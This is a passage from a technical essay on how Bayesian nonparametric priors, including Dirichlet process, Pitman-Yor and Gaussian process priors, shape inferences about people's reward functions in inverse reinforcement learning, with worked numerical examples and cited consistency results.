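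*Prior based model checking* argues that the discreteness is no more troublesome than that of the empirical distribution, which gives each observed value an equal share. This is fair for estimating an average or a cumulative distribution, and Ferguson derived sensible estimates of means, medians and variances from the process. A mixture model also avoids the absurd test, because noisy readings that crowd together count as evidence against a uniform population. But a Dirichlet process, unlike the empirical distribution, predicts that the next person will be an exact copy of someone already observed. Programs such as DPM-BIRL rely on this prediction when they pool demonstrations from people of the same type.

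### Extreme values

Choosing a base measure with long tails, to allow for a few people with extreme values, affects the populations drawn from the prior less than one would expect. Doss and Sellke (1982), in *The Tails of Probabilities Chosen From A Dirichlet Prior*, proved that the tails of a random draw are almost surely much smaller than those of the base measure.

This can happen even though the average share in every region is exactly what G0 specifies. For example, let G0 be the standard normal distribution and α = 1. The average share of people with θ above 3 is 0.135 per cent. The share in a particular population follows a Beta(0.00135, 0.99865) distribution, whose median is about 10⁻²²³. In 98 per cent of populations, fewer than one person in a million has θ above 3. In about 0.3 per cent of populations, more than a tenth of people do, and these populations account for most of the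 average.

Longer tails in G0 don't change this pattern. If G0 gives a small probability g to values above some threshold, the median share above it is about 2^(−1/(αg)). With α = 1 and g = 0.01, that median is about 10⁻³⁰.

The model can still recognise an extreme individual, because before any data the first person's θ has the distribution G0, long tails included. The distortion affects inferences about how common such people are. Suppose the analyst learns the exact θ of twenty people and none is above 3. Without a prior, the data are compatible at the usual 5 per cent level with as many as 14 per cent of the population being above 3, since there would still be a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 1 and a standard normal G0, the posterior probability is 95 per cent that the share is below 10⁻¹⁸. Twenty people cannot justify this near-certainty that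 extreme values are absent. It comes from the prior, even though every extreme value is in the prior's support.

### The functions a kernel can reach

For a Gaussian process, the support depends on the kernel through a space of functions. Take any finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any weights a₁, …, aₙ, and form

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

Let f be a finite sum of the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x). With a squared exponential kernel, f is a sum of smooth bumps of width ℓ. The size of f is the square root of the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space consists of all such functions and their limits under this measure of size. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2008) reviews these spaces in detail.

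van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, explain that the support of a zero-mean process is the closure of this space. It contains every function that members of the space can approximate as closely as one likes. The posterior stays inside the support, so no amount of data can make it settle on a function outside.

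Some kernels have a very small space. For example, a weighted sum of features with independent normal weights, as in DPM-BIRL with a normal G0, is a Gaussian process whose kernel is proportional to the sum of the products xₖx′ₖ. This kernel's space contains only weighted sums of the same features. With only the original features, the reward function of the driver who enjoys speed except near police cars is outside the support.

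The squared exponential kernel reaches every continuous function on a bounded region, whatever its length scale. In one dimension the proof takes three steps:

1. The space contains a bump centred at zero, exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)). Subtracting two bumps with slightly different centres and rescaling gives, in the limit, x times this bump. Further differences give the bump times x², x³ and every higher power, and so times any polynomial.
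2. By a theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval.
3. To approximate a reward r(x), choose a polynomial close to r(x)exp(x²/(2ℓ²)) and multiply it by the bump.

Mathematicians call kernels with this property universal. The Matérn kernels, a common family that produces rougher functions, are also universal, but polynomial kernels of a fixed degree are not. In GPIRL's relevance-weight kernel, any positive weight on a feature preserves universality, while a weight of zero excludes every reward that depends on that feature.

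### Strict prohibitions

If closeness means a small error everywhere, a reward function with a sudden jump is outside the support of a Gaussian process prior with a squared exponential kernel, whose samples are continuous. Suppose someone is happy to borrow a housemate's food up to some limit and considers anything beyond it theft, so their reward is 0 up to the limit and −10 past it. A continuous function has nearly the same value just before and just after the limit, so it must be wrong by at least about 5 on one side.

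If closeness means a small average squared error, the prior's support includes the prohibition, because a steep enough slope differs from it only in a narrow strip. Van der Vaart and van Zanten's theorem for yes-or-no data with a logistic likelihood uses this kind of average, weighted by how often each input occurs. That suits a learner who asks about inputs across the whole range. It is less reassuring when the data are demonstrations, because someone who respects a prohibition seldom goes near the limit, so errors there hardly affect the average.

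The strict exclusion no longer applies when there are finitely many states and no state's reward is an exact linear function of the others' under the kernel. Every list of rewards then has positive density, including lists with a jump, but a jump can still be very improbable. With s = 1 and ℓ = 0.3, the difference between the rewards at two inputs 0.01 apart has a standard deviation of 0.033, so a jump of 2 between them is 60 standard deviations from the prior mean. With the roughest Matérn kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), it is about 8 standard deviations. As van der Vaart and van Zanten note, smoother priors allow faster learning of smooth functions but do worse when the true function is rough.

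The easiest remedy is to add a feature that records which side of the limit the person is on. Inputs on opposite sides are then far apart, so the reward no longer jumps between nearby inputs. The analyst has to know where the limit is or use a kernel that can learn it, as GPIRL's S-shaped transformation is meant to do.

No kernel can represent a prohibition that no benefit could outweigh. Reward functions assign finite numbers, so a large enough reward elsewhere always compensates for a penalty, whether it is −10 or −10,000. This limit comes from using a reward function to describe values, so it applies whichever kernel is chosen.

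### Exclusions that last

If the base measure G0 is bounded, no amount of data can move the posterior outside those bounds. Suppose G0 for θ is uniform between −1 and 1, and one person's true θ is 3. After 20 readings with an average of 3, the posterior for this person is concentrated just below the upper bound, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of about 0.025. It implies with high confidence that this person cares slightly less about others' benefit than about their own convenience, when they actually care three times as much about others' benefit.

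In a mixture model, the analyst sees only noisy behaviour, which has positive probability under every θ, so Bayes' rule determines the update and every type keeps a reward within the support of G0. Ferguson's estimate of the population, by contrast, converges to the truth even when the truth lies outside that support, because he assumes the analyst observes people's exact values and his updating formula adds the number of people observed at each value. An observation outside the support has probability zero under the prior, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine how to update on it.

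A missing feature is harder to notice because no estimate ends up at a bound. Suppose the features in the shared kitchen record how full the sink is and whether the person is late, but not whether a housemate is asleep next door. Every reward function in the support must then value washing up the same whether or not the housemate is asleep. If the person washes up 90 per cent of the time when the housemate is awake and 10 per cent when the housemate is asleep, then, considering only the immediate choice and with β = 1, the true advantage of washing up is 2.2 when the housemate is awake and −2.2 when the housemate is asleep. After 1,000 observations of each case, a model without the feature estimates a single advantage of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.045, a precise estimate that wrongly implies the person is indifferent to washing up.

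A Dirichlet process mixture may respond differently to a missing feature, since it groups demonstrations. If each demonstration comes from a single evening, the mixture could put the quiet evenings in one type and the others in a second. That would improve its predictions, but an analyst might then report two kinds of people when all the demonstrations came from one considerate person. A universal kernel doesn't help with a missing feature either, because it can approximate any continuous function of the features it receives, but not functions that depend on other features.

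### Exclusions that cost little

Other restrictions exclude almost nothing that behaviour could reveal, even though they look severe. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a prior that requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. Taken literally, this means that nobody dislikes anything and everyone has the same total reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf chose this prior over an earlier, less constrained one that drew each reward independently from a Beta distribution.

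The restriction does little harm in a discounted problem that never ends, because any reward function on a finite set of states has an equivalent in the support. For example, if three states have rewards of −4, 0 and 6, subtracting the lowest reward gives 0, 4 and 10, and dividing by their sum gives 0, 0.29 and 0.71. Neither step changes the best policy. Boltzmann behaviour also stays the same if β is multiplied by the sum, 14, which the model allows because it infers β separately. If a person values all states equally, the sum is zero and can't be used as a divisor, but rewards of one third each represent the same preferences.

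Adding a constant to every reward can change behavior when a person can end the process. Someone who loses 1 on every step by staying would leave at once. A prior that allows no negative rewards cannot represent this person, because leaving is never strictly better than staying. Treating "gone" as another state with its own reward solves this. Adding 1 to each reward then changes −1 for staying and 0 for being gone to 0 and 1, and the person still leaves.

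The assumption that the set of states is finite also matters. In a continuous space, the natural extension is to draw the reward measure from a Dirichlet process, whose draws are discrete. All the reward would then fall on individual points, so the prior could only approximate the values of someone who likes every state in a region equally.

Whether a bound is harmful can depend on what else the analyst fixes. In the example with θ, the weight on the person's own convenience is always 1, so limiting θ to at most 1 excludes everyone who cares more about others than about themselves. If both weights can vary between −1 and 1 and β has no upper limit, weights of 1/3 and 1 with β three times as large produce the same behaviour as weights of 1 and 3. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' exoskeleton kernel forces the reward of the starting setting to be zero, but this is harmless because comparisons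 reveal only differences in reward, which the kernel can still represent.

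## Centring: where inference falls back when data run out

A prior's support can include values far from its centre, but estimates stay near the centre until data move them. The centre is the base measure G0 for a population of people and the mean function for a Gaussian process. Under some of these priors the centre soon stops mattering, but under others it continues to influence estimates however much data arrives.

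### The next person under a Dirichlet process

Suppose an analyst knows the exact θ of n people, and n_A of them fall in some region A. The prior already counts αG0(A) imaginary people there and α in total, so the probability that the next person falls in A is

(αG0(A) + n_A) / (α + n) = [α/(α + n)] × G0(A) + [n/(α + n)] × (n_A/n)

The predictive distribution for the next person's θ is a weighted average of the base measure G0 and the observed frequencies. After twenty people, G0 has a weight of 20 per cent if α = 5 and about 5 per cent if α = 1. If G0 is the standard normal distribution and all twenty people have a positive θ, the probability that the next person has a negative θ is 10 per cent if α = 5 and 2.4 per cent if α = 1.

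The weight on G0 goes to zero as n grows, falling to 1 per cent once 99α people have been observed, and it shrinks faster than sampling error. Suppose G0 has mean 0 and the observed people have an average θ of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 5 and twenty people, G0 pulls the predicted average down by 0.4, which is more than the standard error of 0.22. With 2,000 people, the pull is 0.005 and the standard error is 0.022.

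However, these observations never change G0 itself. If 2,000 people all have a θ between 2 and 4, the model still gives the next new type an even chance of a negative θ. The prediction for the next person is good only because the model assigns such a low probability to that person being a new type.

### Pitman-Yor priors and values that never repeat

Under a Pitman-Yor process, new types can remain common. After we observe n people who fall into K types, the probability that the next person is a new type is (α + σK)/(α + n). *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* shows that the Dirichlet process is the only prior of this general kind for which that probability depends on n alone.

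If θ varies continuously across people and the analyst observes it exactly, no two people match, so K = n. The weight on G0 is then

(α + σn) / (α + n), which tends to σ as n grows

With n types of one person each, the discount takes σn from their weights in total, and the sequential rule gives all of that to new types, whose values come from G0. The observed values keep a total weight of n(1 − σ)/(α + n), which tends to 1 − σ, and with enough people they are distributed like the true population. The prediction for the next person therefore converges to

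(1 − σ) × the true population + σ × G0

*Large sample asymptotics for the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process* (James, 2007) proves that the whole posterior converges to this mixture. The two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process is another name for the Pitman-Yor process. James divides the possible values into regions and shows that the expected squared distance between a population drawn from the posterior and the prediction is at most 1/(α + n + 1). The posterior therefore narrows around the prediction as n grows, even if the prediction is wrong.

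Suppose θ is spread evenly between 2 and 4 across the population, and the analyst uses σ = 0.5 with a standard normal G0. In the limit, the posterior puts the population average at 1.5 instead of 3 and implies that a quarter of people would pay to make others worse off. After observing a million people, none of whom has a negative θ, the posterior standard deviation of that share is at most 0.1 percentage points.

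The Dirichlet process gets the right answer here because the copies it predicts have the same distribution as the true values, even though exact copies never occur in a continuous population. The Pitman-Yor process correctly gives more probability to a new value, but wrongly places that value according to G0. Under the prior, the values of the types are independent draws, so seeing a thousand types between 2 and 4 doesn't make the next one more likely to fall there.

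*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (Franssen and van der Vaart, 2021) gives the posterior's limit for populations that are partly continuous. If 70 per cent of people are indifferent to others (θ = 0) and the rest vary continuously, then with σ = 0.5 the posterior in the limit correctly places 70 per cent of its mass at θ = 0, but only 15 per cent on the continuous part and the remaining 15 per cent on G0.

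Estimating the discount σ from the data makes this worse. A larger σ makes matches less probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate of σ tends to 1 whenever part of the population varies continuously, as Franssen and van der Vaart prove. At σ = 1, the limit formula replaces the continuous part entirely with G0.

### A posterior that converges to the prior guess

Gibbs-type priors are a family in which the probability of a new type depends only on n and K, and the Pitman-Yor process belongs to it. De Blasi, Lijoi and Prünster (2011), in *On consistency of Gibbs-type priors*, present a member of the family whose posterior ends up at G0 alone when values vary continuously. This prior first draws the number of types x from

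π(x) = γ(1 − γ)(2 − γ)…(x − 1 − γ) / x!, with γ between 0 and 1

Given x types, the prior treats every way of dividing the population among them as equally likely and draws each type's value from G0. At γ = 0.5, the prior gives probability one half to there being only one type, but large numbers of types are probable enough to make the expected number infinite.

If the first n people fall into K types, the probability that the next person is a new type is K(K − γ)/(n(n + γ)). When no two people match, K = n and this equals (n − γ)/(n + γ), which tends to 1 as n grows. The table gives the weight on G0 under several priors when all observed values differ.

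| Prior | 1 person | 20 people | 1,000 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 50% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Dirichlet, α = 5 | 83% | 20% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Pitman-Yor, α = 1, σ = 0.5 | 75% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Heavy-tailed Gibbs-type, γ = 0.5 | 33% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, each person without a match is evidence for more types, and the prior gives substantial probability to numbers of types far larger than n. The next person is then almost certain to be a new type, and predictions about new types come only from G0. An analyst using this prior would therefore move closer to G0, their initial guess, with each unmatched person they observed.

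The outcome depends on how quickly π(x) falls. De Blasi and colleagues show that if the number of types instead follows a Poisson distribution restricted to positive numbers, the weight on G0 goes to zero and the posterior converges to the true population. If each extra type multiplies the probability by a fixed factor η, the weight tends to (2 − η − 2√(1 − η))/η, which is 17 per cent at η = 0.5 and 52 per cent at η = 0.9. An analyst is unlikely to have a considered opinion about the tail of this distribution, yet it determines whether the posterior converges to the true population.

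De Blasi and colleagues prove that these priors nonetheless have full support, as long as every number of types has positive probability and G0 covers the whole space. They also cite Freedman's 1963 result that having the truth in the support guarantees learning only when the set of possible observations is finite.

### Populations that do fall into types

The failures above occur only when values never repeat. If people share exact values, K grows more slowly than n, even with infinitely many types, so σK/n goes to zero and the Pitman-Yor posterior converges to the true population. With σ = 0.5, α = 1 and 1,000 people in six types, the weight on G0 is only 0.4 per cent.

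The convergence can still be slow. Franssen and van der Vaart show that the posterior is centred away from the observed frequencies by approximately

(σK/n) × (G0 − U)

where U is the distribution that gives each distinct observed value an equal share. The discount takes the same amount from every type, which is why U appears here and not the observed frequencies. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so the bias is negligible for questions about shares only if K grows more slowly than √n. If the share of the k-th largest type is proportional to 1/k^a, this requires a > 2. For the population average the condition can be stricter. When the types' values are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it requires a > 4.

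They tested this with simulated populations whose values were whole numbers. The prior had σ = 0.5, α = 1 and a normal G0 with mean 1 and variance 1. They counted how often a 95 per cent posterior interval contained the true share of values that were 2 or more.

| Observations | Six types | Shares ∝ 1/k² | Shares ∝ 1/k^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% | 23.1% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 79.0% | 3.5% |
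| 10,000 | 94.0% | 84.5% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 83.8% | 0% |

In the last column, 10,000 observations contain roughly 650 distinct values. The formula gives a bias of about −2.8 percentage points, while the interval extends only about 1 point either side of its centre. More data reduce the bias but shrink the interval faster, so the interval is more likely to miss the true value.

A positive discount seems most appropriate for a population with a long tail of small types, yet the bias grows with σ. Estimating σ from the data doesn't remove the bias, although an analyst who knows σ and G0 can calculate and subtract it.

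### Noisy behaviour

The limit theorem does not apply to mixture models such as DPM-BIRL, where the analyst sees only noisy behaviour. In the example with θ spread evenly between 2 and 4, a population made half of the truth and half of G0 would produce readings below zero 25 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for the true population. The probability of seeing no negative readings in twenty is 0.3 per cent under the half-and-half population and 92 per cent under the true one, so the likelihood quickly favours the truth. People with similar values can also share a type, so the model need not treat each person as new.

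The theorem can still apply when an analyst estimates a separate reward function for each person and then treats the estimates as exact observations under a Pitman-Yor prior, because no two estimates will match.

Statisticians who study these priors generally reserve them for modelling discrete distributions. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* advises that "under no circumstance" should anyone apply them directly to continuous data, and recommends mixtures instead. De Blasi, Lijoi and Prünster (2013) argue that the inconsistency is not a reason to reject the priors outright, because they are meant for discrete distributions.

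Results for mixtures are much better. *Adaptive Bayesian density estimation using Pitman-Yor or normalized inverse-Gaussian process kernel mixtures* (2012) derives rates at which the posterior approaches the true density of the observations, under conditions on the tails of the true mixing distribution and of G0. In reward inference, that density describes behaviour, while the distribution of rewards is the mixing distribution. *Convergence Rates for Latent Mixing Measures in Infinite Homoscedastic Location-Scale Mixture Models* (2026) notes that convergence of the density does not fully describe convergence of the mixing distribution. Infinite mixtures can recover both when there are finitely many true types and the noise model is right, according to the survey of results in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022).

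*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) proves this, with a rate, for models like that of the twenty people, where each reading is a person's value plus noise. The theorem requires the values to lie in a bounded region and G0 to have positive density at every true type. If these conditions hold, the choice of G0 doesn't affect where the posterior ends up.

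These theorems assume that different values lead to different behaviour, which often fails for reward functions. For example, G0 alone determines the posterior for the weight on blue in Katupilla and Lakshminath's default grid.

### Gaussian processes and the return to the mean

The same thing happens within one person's reward function, in situations the person never faced. Suppose an analyst learns that the reward at input x is r. With prior mean m, the expected reward at another input x′ is

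m + [k(x′, x)/k(x, x)] × (r − m)

This is the one-observation case of the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution, which the lecture slides *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* give for a mean of zero. With a squared exponential kernel, the ratio is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the inputs.

If m = 0, the prior variance is 1 and ℓ = 1, and the analyst learns that the reward at one point is −5, then the expected reward is −3.0 at a distance of 1 from that point, −0.7 at 2 and −0.06 at 3. The standard deviations are 0.80, 0.99 and 1.00, so the model is almost back to its prior three length scales away. Raising the prior variance to 25 would make the −5 less surprising and multiply the standard deviations by five, but leave the expected rewards unchanged, because the prior variance cancels out of the formula for the expected reward.

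A Gaussian process's mean loses influence only near the observations, relative to the length scale, so more data from the same place do little to reduce its influence elsewhere. For example, a driver's thousandth trip on the same motorway adds almost no information about their rewards on mountain roads. The base measure of a Dirichlet process, by contrast, loses influence as the number of people grows.

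A mean of zero is common partly because it is convenient. As Neal (2011) explains in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, the covariances determine the prior once all the means are zero, so the analyst only has to choose a kernel. The meaning of zero depends on the other rewards, even though it looks neutral. Choices alone usually do not determine the overall level of the reward, so the prior centres the inferred rewards around zero. An expected reward of zero for an unfamiliar situation therefore means that the situation is expected to be about as good as the middle of the familiar ones.

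A planner that maximises expected reward can favour unfamiliar states when familiar ones have negative inferred rewards. Suppose the inferred reward is −0.2 on each ordinary square of a grid and close to zero on squares far from any demonstration. Ignoring discounting, a route through ten ordinary squares has a total reward of −2 and a route through ten unfamiliar ones has a total close to zero, so the planner will take the unfamiliar route. In the shared kitchen, suppose scrubbing the floor has an inferred reward of −1, and nobody has ever mixed bleach with an ammonia cleaner. If the features represent mixing them as similar to ordinary cleaning, the kernel gives it a similar reward. If they represent it as unlike anything observed, its expected reward is zero, and the planner prefers it to scrubbing the floor.

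### When avoidance is evidence

People often avoid bad situations, but this can reveal what they think of those situations only if they could have entered them. In the Boltzmann likelihood, a situation's reward affects the probability of a choice only through the Q-values of actions that might lead to that situation.

Suppose that on twenty occasions a person can either stay put for a reward of 0 or take a step that brings a single reward r. They stay put every time. With β = 1 and a standard normal prior for r, the inferred reward depends on what the step involves:

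| What the step involves | Posterior mean of r |
|---|---|
| It leads to the situation at no cost | −2.2 |
| It leads there at a cost of 3 | −0.7 |
| It leads there one time in a hundred, and otherwise to 0 | −0.1 |
| No available step leads there | 0 |

In the second row, the cost already explains most of the avoidance. In the last row, r does not appear in the likelihood, so its posterior equals its prior however many choices the person made.

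Methods such as GPIRL account for avoidance automatically, because they compute the value of the actions the person rejected. Comparison data don't capture avoidance, since people judge only the options they are shown. Avoidance may also provide the least evidence about the most dangerous situations. If a household keeps its bleach in a locked cupboard, its members' behaviour around the sink reveals nothing about how bad they think it would be to mix the bleach with something else.

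The inference also assumes that people know what their actions will cause. Someone who doesn't know that the two cleaners react may mix them or keep them apart by chance, and the model would treat either choice as evidence of what they want.

### Choosing a different centre

One precaution is to lower the prior mean, so that unfamiliar situations count as bad until there is evidence that they aren't. With m = −2 and the same kernel, a known reward of −5 gives expected rewards of −3.8, −2.4 and −2.0 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. A known reward of 2 gives 0.4, −1.5 and −2.0, whereas with a mean of zero it gives 1.2, 0.3 and 0.02. But a planner will then also avoid many unfamiliar situations that are harmless or good.

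This works only if something fixes the level of the reward, such as a direct rating or an outside option with a known value, like the third option in the earlier example with A and B. If the analyst infers every reward from choices in a process that never ends, a constant mean of −2 adds the same amount to familiar and unfamiliar rewards. This changes no choice, so the policy is no more cautious than before, although the analyst would believe it was.

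Pessimism has an effect only if it is greater for unfamiliar situations than for familiar ones. A planner can achieve this by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each expected reward. In the example with the known reward of −5, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the estimate at a distance of 3 from −0.06 to −2.06 and leaves the −5 unchanged. When the data are choices, the planner should use the uncertainty about the difference in reward between each situation and a familiar one, because uncertainty about the overall level of reward doesn't affect what it should do.

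The size of this penalty still comes from the prior. If the prior standard deviation of the reward were 5 instead of 1, the penalty at a distance of 3 would be 10 instead of 2. Far from the data, there are no observations to check the penalty against directly, so the analyst is assuming that the kernel's variance is the same there as where people were observed.

When modelling a population, an analyst can learn the base measure instead of fixing it. Suppose people fall into three types, with θ equal to 2, 3 and 4, and G0 is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ. If the prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 10, the posterior mean of μ is 2.9. The probability that a fourth type has a negative θ is then 0.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under a fixed standard normal G0.

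Each type supplies one draw from the base measure G0, however many people belong to it. A thousand people in three types therefore supply only three draws, so the analyst learns G0 slowly when there are few types. If there are also many reward features, the prior on G0 will determine much of the answer.

Learning the base measure reduces the Pitman-Yor problem but does not solve it. Franssen and van der Vaart point out that, if part of the population varies continuously, the posterior is right only when G0 equals that part, and finding such a G0 is the original problem. Learning the mean and variance of a normal G0 would still help considerably in the example with θ spread evenly between 2 and 4. With σ = 0.5, the posterior limit would have the correct average and place about 4 per cent of people outside that range, compared with about 49 per cent under a fixed standard normal G0.

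If a feature affects nobody's behaviour, the types supply no information about how people value it, so learning G0 alone leaves the distribution for that weight where the analyst's prior put it. The analyst can tie the weights for blue and red together by assuming that people feel similarly about the two colours, but demonstrations in a grid without blue objects would fit just as well if the opposite were true.

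## The concentration parameter and the number of types of people

An analyst who sets the concentration parameter α, or the discount σ of a Pitman-Yor process, also predicts how many types of people there are.

### The number of types before any data

Under a Dirichlet process, the i-th person opens a new type with probability α/(α + i − 1), however the earlier people fell into types. The expected number of types among n people is the sum of these probabilities:

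E(Kₙ) = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

With α = 1 and twenty people, the expected number of types is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, as in Escobar's table. Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, derived the sum and approximated it for n people by α log((n + α)/α), so the expected number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of people.

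Under a Pitman-Yor process, the chance of a new type also depends on how many types there already are, so the expectation has to be built up one person at a time:

E(Kₙ₊₁) = E(Kₙ) + (α + σE(Kₙ))/(α + n)

With α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the first three values are 1, 1.75 and 2.375. Adding α/σ to both sides shows that each new person multiplies E(Kₙ) + α/σ by 1 + σ/(α + n). In the long run, the product of these factors grows in proportion to n^σ.

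| People | Dirichlet, α = 1 | Dirichlet, α = 5 | Pitman-Yor, α = 1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 27 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 62 | 2,255 |

When the number of people is large, doubling it adds about 0.7α types under the Dirichlet process but multiplies the number of types by about 1.4 under this Pitman-Yor process. With twenty people, the last two priors give almost the same expected number of types, so an analyst who checks only a small sample will not see how much they differ for a large one.

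A prior can also make some answers very improbable, which the average does not show. With twenty people, the probability that everyone shares one reward function is 5 per cent when α = 1 and one in 42,504 when α = 5.

Some analysts use the formula to choose α. *Dirichlet process mixture model based on topologically augmented signal representation* (2024), which groups the sounds infants make, uses earlier research to set α so that the expected number of groups is around five. This choice is transparent, but finding about five groups is then weak evidence that there are five.

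If people's exact values were observable, α could be estimated as accurately as desired from enough people. Korwar and Hollander (1973), in *Contributions to the Theory of Dirichlet Processes*, proved that the number of types among n people, divided by log n, converges to α as n grows. Antoniak showed that when G0 is continuous, the number of types contains all the information about α. Twenty people split 19 to 1 between two types therefore give the same evidence about α as twenty split 10 to 10. Estimates of α improve very slowly with more people because the number of types grows slowly. If α is 1, an estimate based on the exact values of all eight billion people alive would still have a standard error of about 20 per cent.

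### Why a tiny α does not express ignorance

Sethuraman and Tiwari pointed out in 1982 that as α approaches zero, the prior converges to a very informative one, under which everyone in the population has the same value, drawn from G0. Setting α close to zero is therefore not a way to add no information, even though α works like a number of imaginary people and a value near zero does remove the influence of G0 once people's exact values are known.

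In the stick-breaking construction, a tiny α makes the first piece nearly the whole stick. Antoniak's formula for the probability that n people all share one value is

(n − 1)! / [(α + 1)(α + 2)…(α + n − 1)]

For twenty people, the prior probability that all of them are of the same type is 5 per cent at α = 1, 71 per cent at α = 0.1 and 97 per cent at α = 0.01. An analyst who chose α = 0.01 to avoid influencing the result would start out almost certain that there is only one type of person.

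Clear evidence can overturn that belief. Suppose ten people have readings that average 0 and ten have readings that average 4, with a standard normal G0. At α = 0.01, the prior odds favour a single type over this particular split by about 92 million to one. But the readings are so much more probable under the split that the posterior odds favour it by about five million to one. One unusual person provides much weaker evidence.

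### A lone dissenter

Suppose fifteen people form a type with θ = 0, and a sixteenth person has a reading of 3. Let α = 1, and let G0 be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

The weight for joining the existing type is its size times the density of a reading of 3 when θ = 0:

15 × exp(−9/2)/√(2π) = 15 × 0.00443 = 0.0665

The weight for a new type is α times the density of the same reading averaged over G0. A new type's θ has variance 9 and the noise adds 1, so the reading of its first member is normal with mean 0 and variance 10:

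1 × exp(−9/20)/√(20π) = 0.0804

The probability of a new type is therefore 0.0804/(0.0804 + 0.0665), or 55 per cent. The table below shows the same calculation for other base measures. The last column is the person's posterior mean, which allows for both possibilities.

| Standard deviation of G0 | Weight for a new type | Probability of a new type | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0297 | 31% | 0.46 |
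| 3 | 0.0804 | 55% | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.0380 | 36% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 6% | 0.17 |

A narrow G0 makes values near 3 improbable. A very wide one spreads its probability over values in the hundreds and leaves little near 3. For this reading, the probability of a new type peaks at only 55 per cent, when the standard deviation is about 2.8. As the standard deviation grows without limit, the probability of a new type goes to zero for any reading. Widening G0 to allow for unusual people can therefore make them harder to find.

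A larger majority also makes a new type less probable. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls from 55 to 11 per cent if the majority has 150 members, and to 1.2 per cent if it has 1,500. Some of this fall is justified, since about two in every 1,500 people with θ = 0 will have a reading above 3 by chance. More readings from the dissenter raise the probability. Under the widest G0 in the table, a second reading of 3 raises it from 6 to 79 per cent, and a third raises it above 99 per cent.

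The problem gets worse when a reward function has many parts. Suppose there are ten weights instead of one, with a separate reading for each. The majority has a value of 0 on all ten, and the sixteenth person's readings are 3 on the first and 0 on the other nine. With a standard normal G0 for each weight, the probability of a new type drops from 31 to 2 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3, it drops from 55 per cent to about one in 26,000. It drops because a new type draws all ten weights afresh from G0, so it would agree with the majority on nine of them only by coincidence. Many real dissenters probably share most of the majority's values, but this prior makes such people very improbable.

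### One type of person, several types reported

A Dirichlet process mixture can also overestimate the number of types. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, considered a simple case in which everyone has θ = 0, the readings have variance 1, and the analyst uses the correct noise model with a standard normal G0. They proved that as the number of people grows, the posterior probability that there is only one type goes to zero. Their main proof uses α = 1, and they note that it extends to any fixed positive α.

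The argument compares putting all n people in one type with splitting one person off into a second type. For a particular person, the prior odds of that split are α/(n − 1). Any of the n people could be the one split off, so the total prior odds are close to α however large n is. Because the new type can have a value very close to 0, the split lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most about 1.4 when the average reading is near zero. The odds of two types against one therefore stay above roughly 0.7α, so no amount of data can make it certain that there is only one type.

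Larger breakaway groups push the probability to zero. Splits in which k people leave have total prior odds of about α/k, and on average they fit the data well enough to contribute. Summed over k, these odds are α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

The effect is already large in a small sample. If all twenty readings are exactly 0 and α = 1, the posterior probability of one type is only 15 per cent, up from 5 per cent before any data, and the expected number of types falls only from 3.6 to 2.8. Further readings of exactly 0 reduce that probability towards about 11 per cent.

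Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, argue that the main cause of the inconsistency is how the prior divides people among a given number of types, rather than the growth in the number of types under the prior. Under a Dirichlet process, once the number of types is given, the probability of a list of type sizes is proportional to one over their product, which favours very uneven splits. If 1,000 people fall into exactly two types, there is a 39 per cent chance that the smaller type has ten members or fewer. The prior therefore always places only a small penalty on adding a tiny extra type.

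Their second paper proves that the posterior also does not settle on the true number of components for Pitman-Yor mixtures with many kinds of noise. This includes any discrete data for which at least one observation is possible under every parameter value, provided that G0 is continuous. A Boltzmann likelihood with finitely many states and actions meets this condition for demonstrations of a fixed length, because every available action has positive probability under every reward function. The result therefore applies to models such as DPM-BIRL when α is fixed.

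Alamichel and colleagues extended the result to other Gibbs-type priors. A positive discount σ seems to make the problem worse. *Posterior Distribution for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (2019) gives lower bounds on the odds of extra types when G0 is normal. Under a Dirichlet process, the bound is proportional to α/s², where s is the number of types. A Pitman-Yor process adds a term proportional to σ/s, which falls more slowly as s grows.

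### Putting a prior on α

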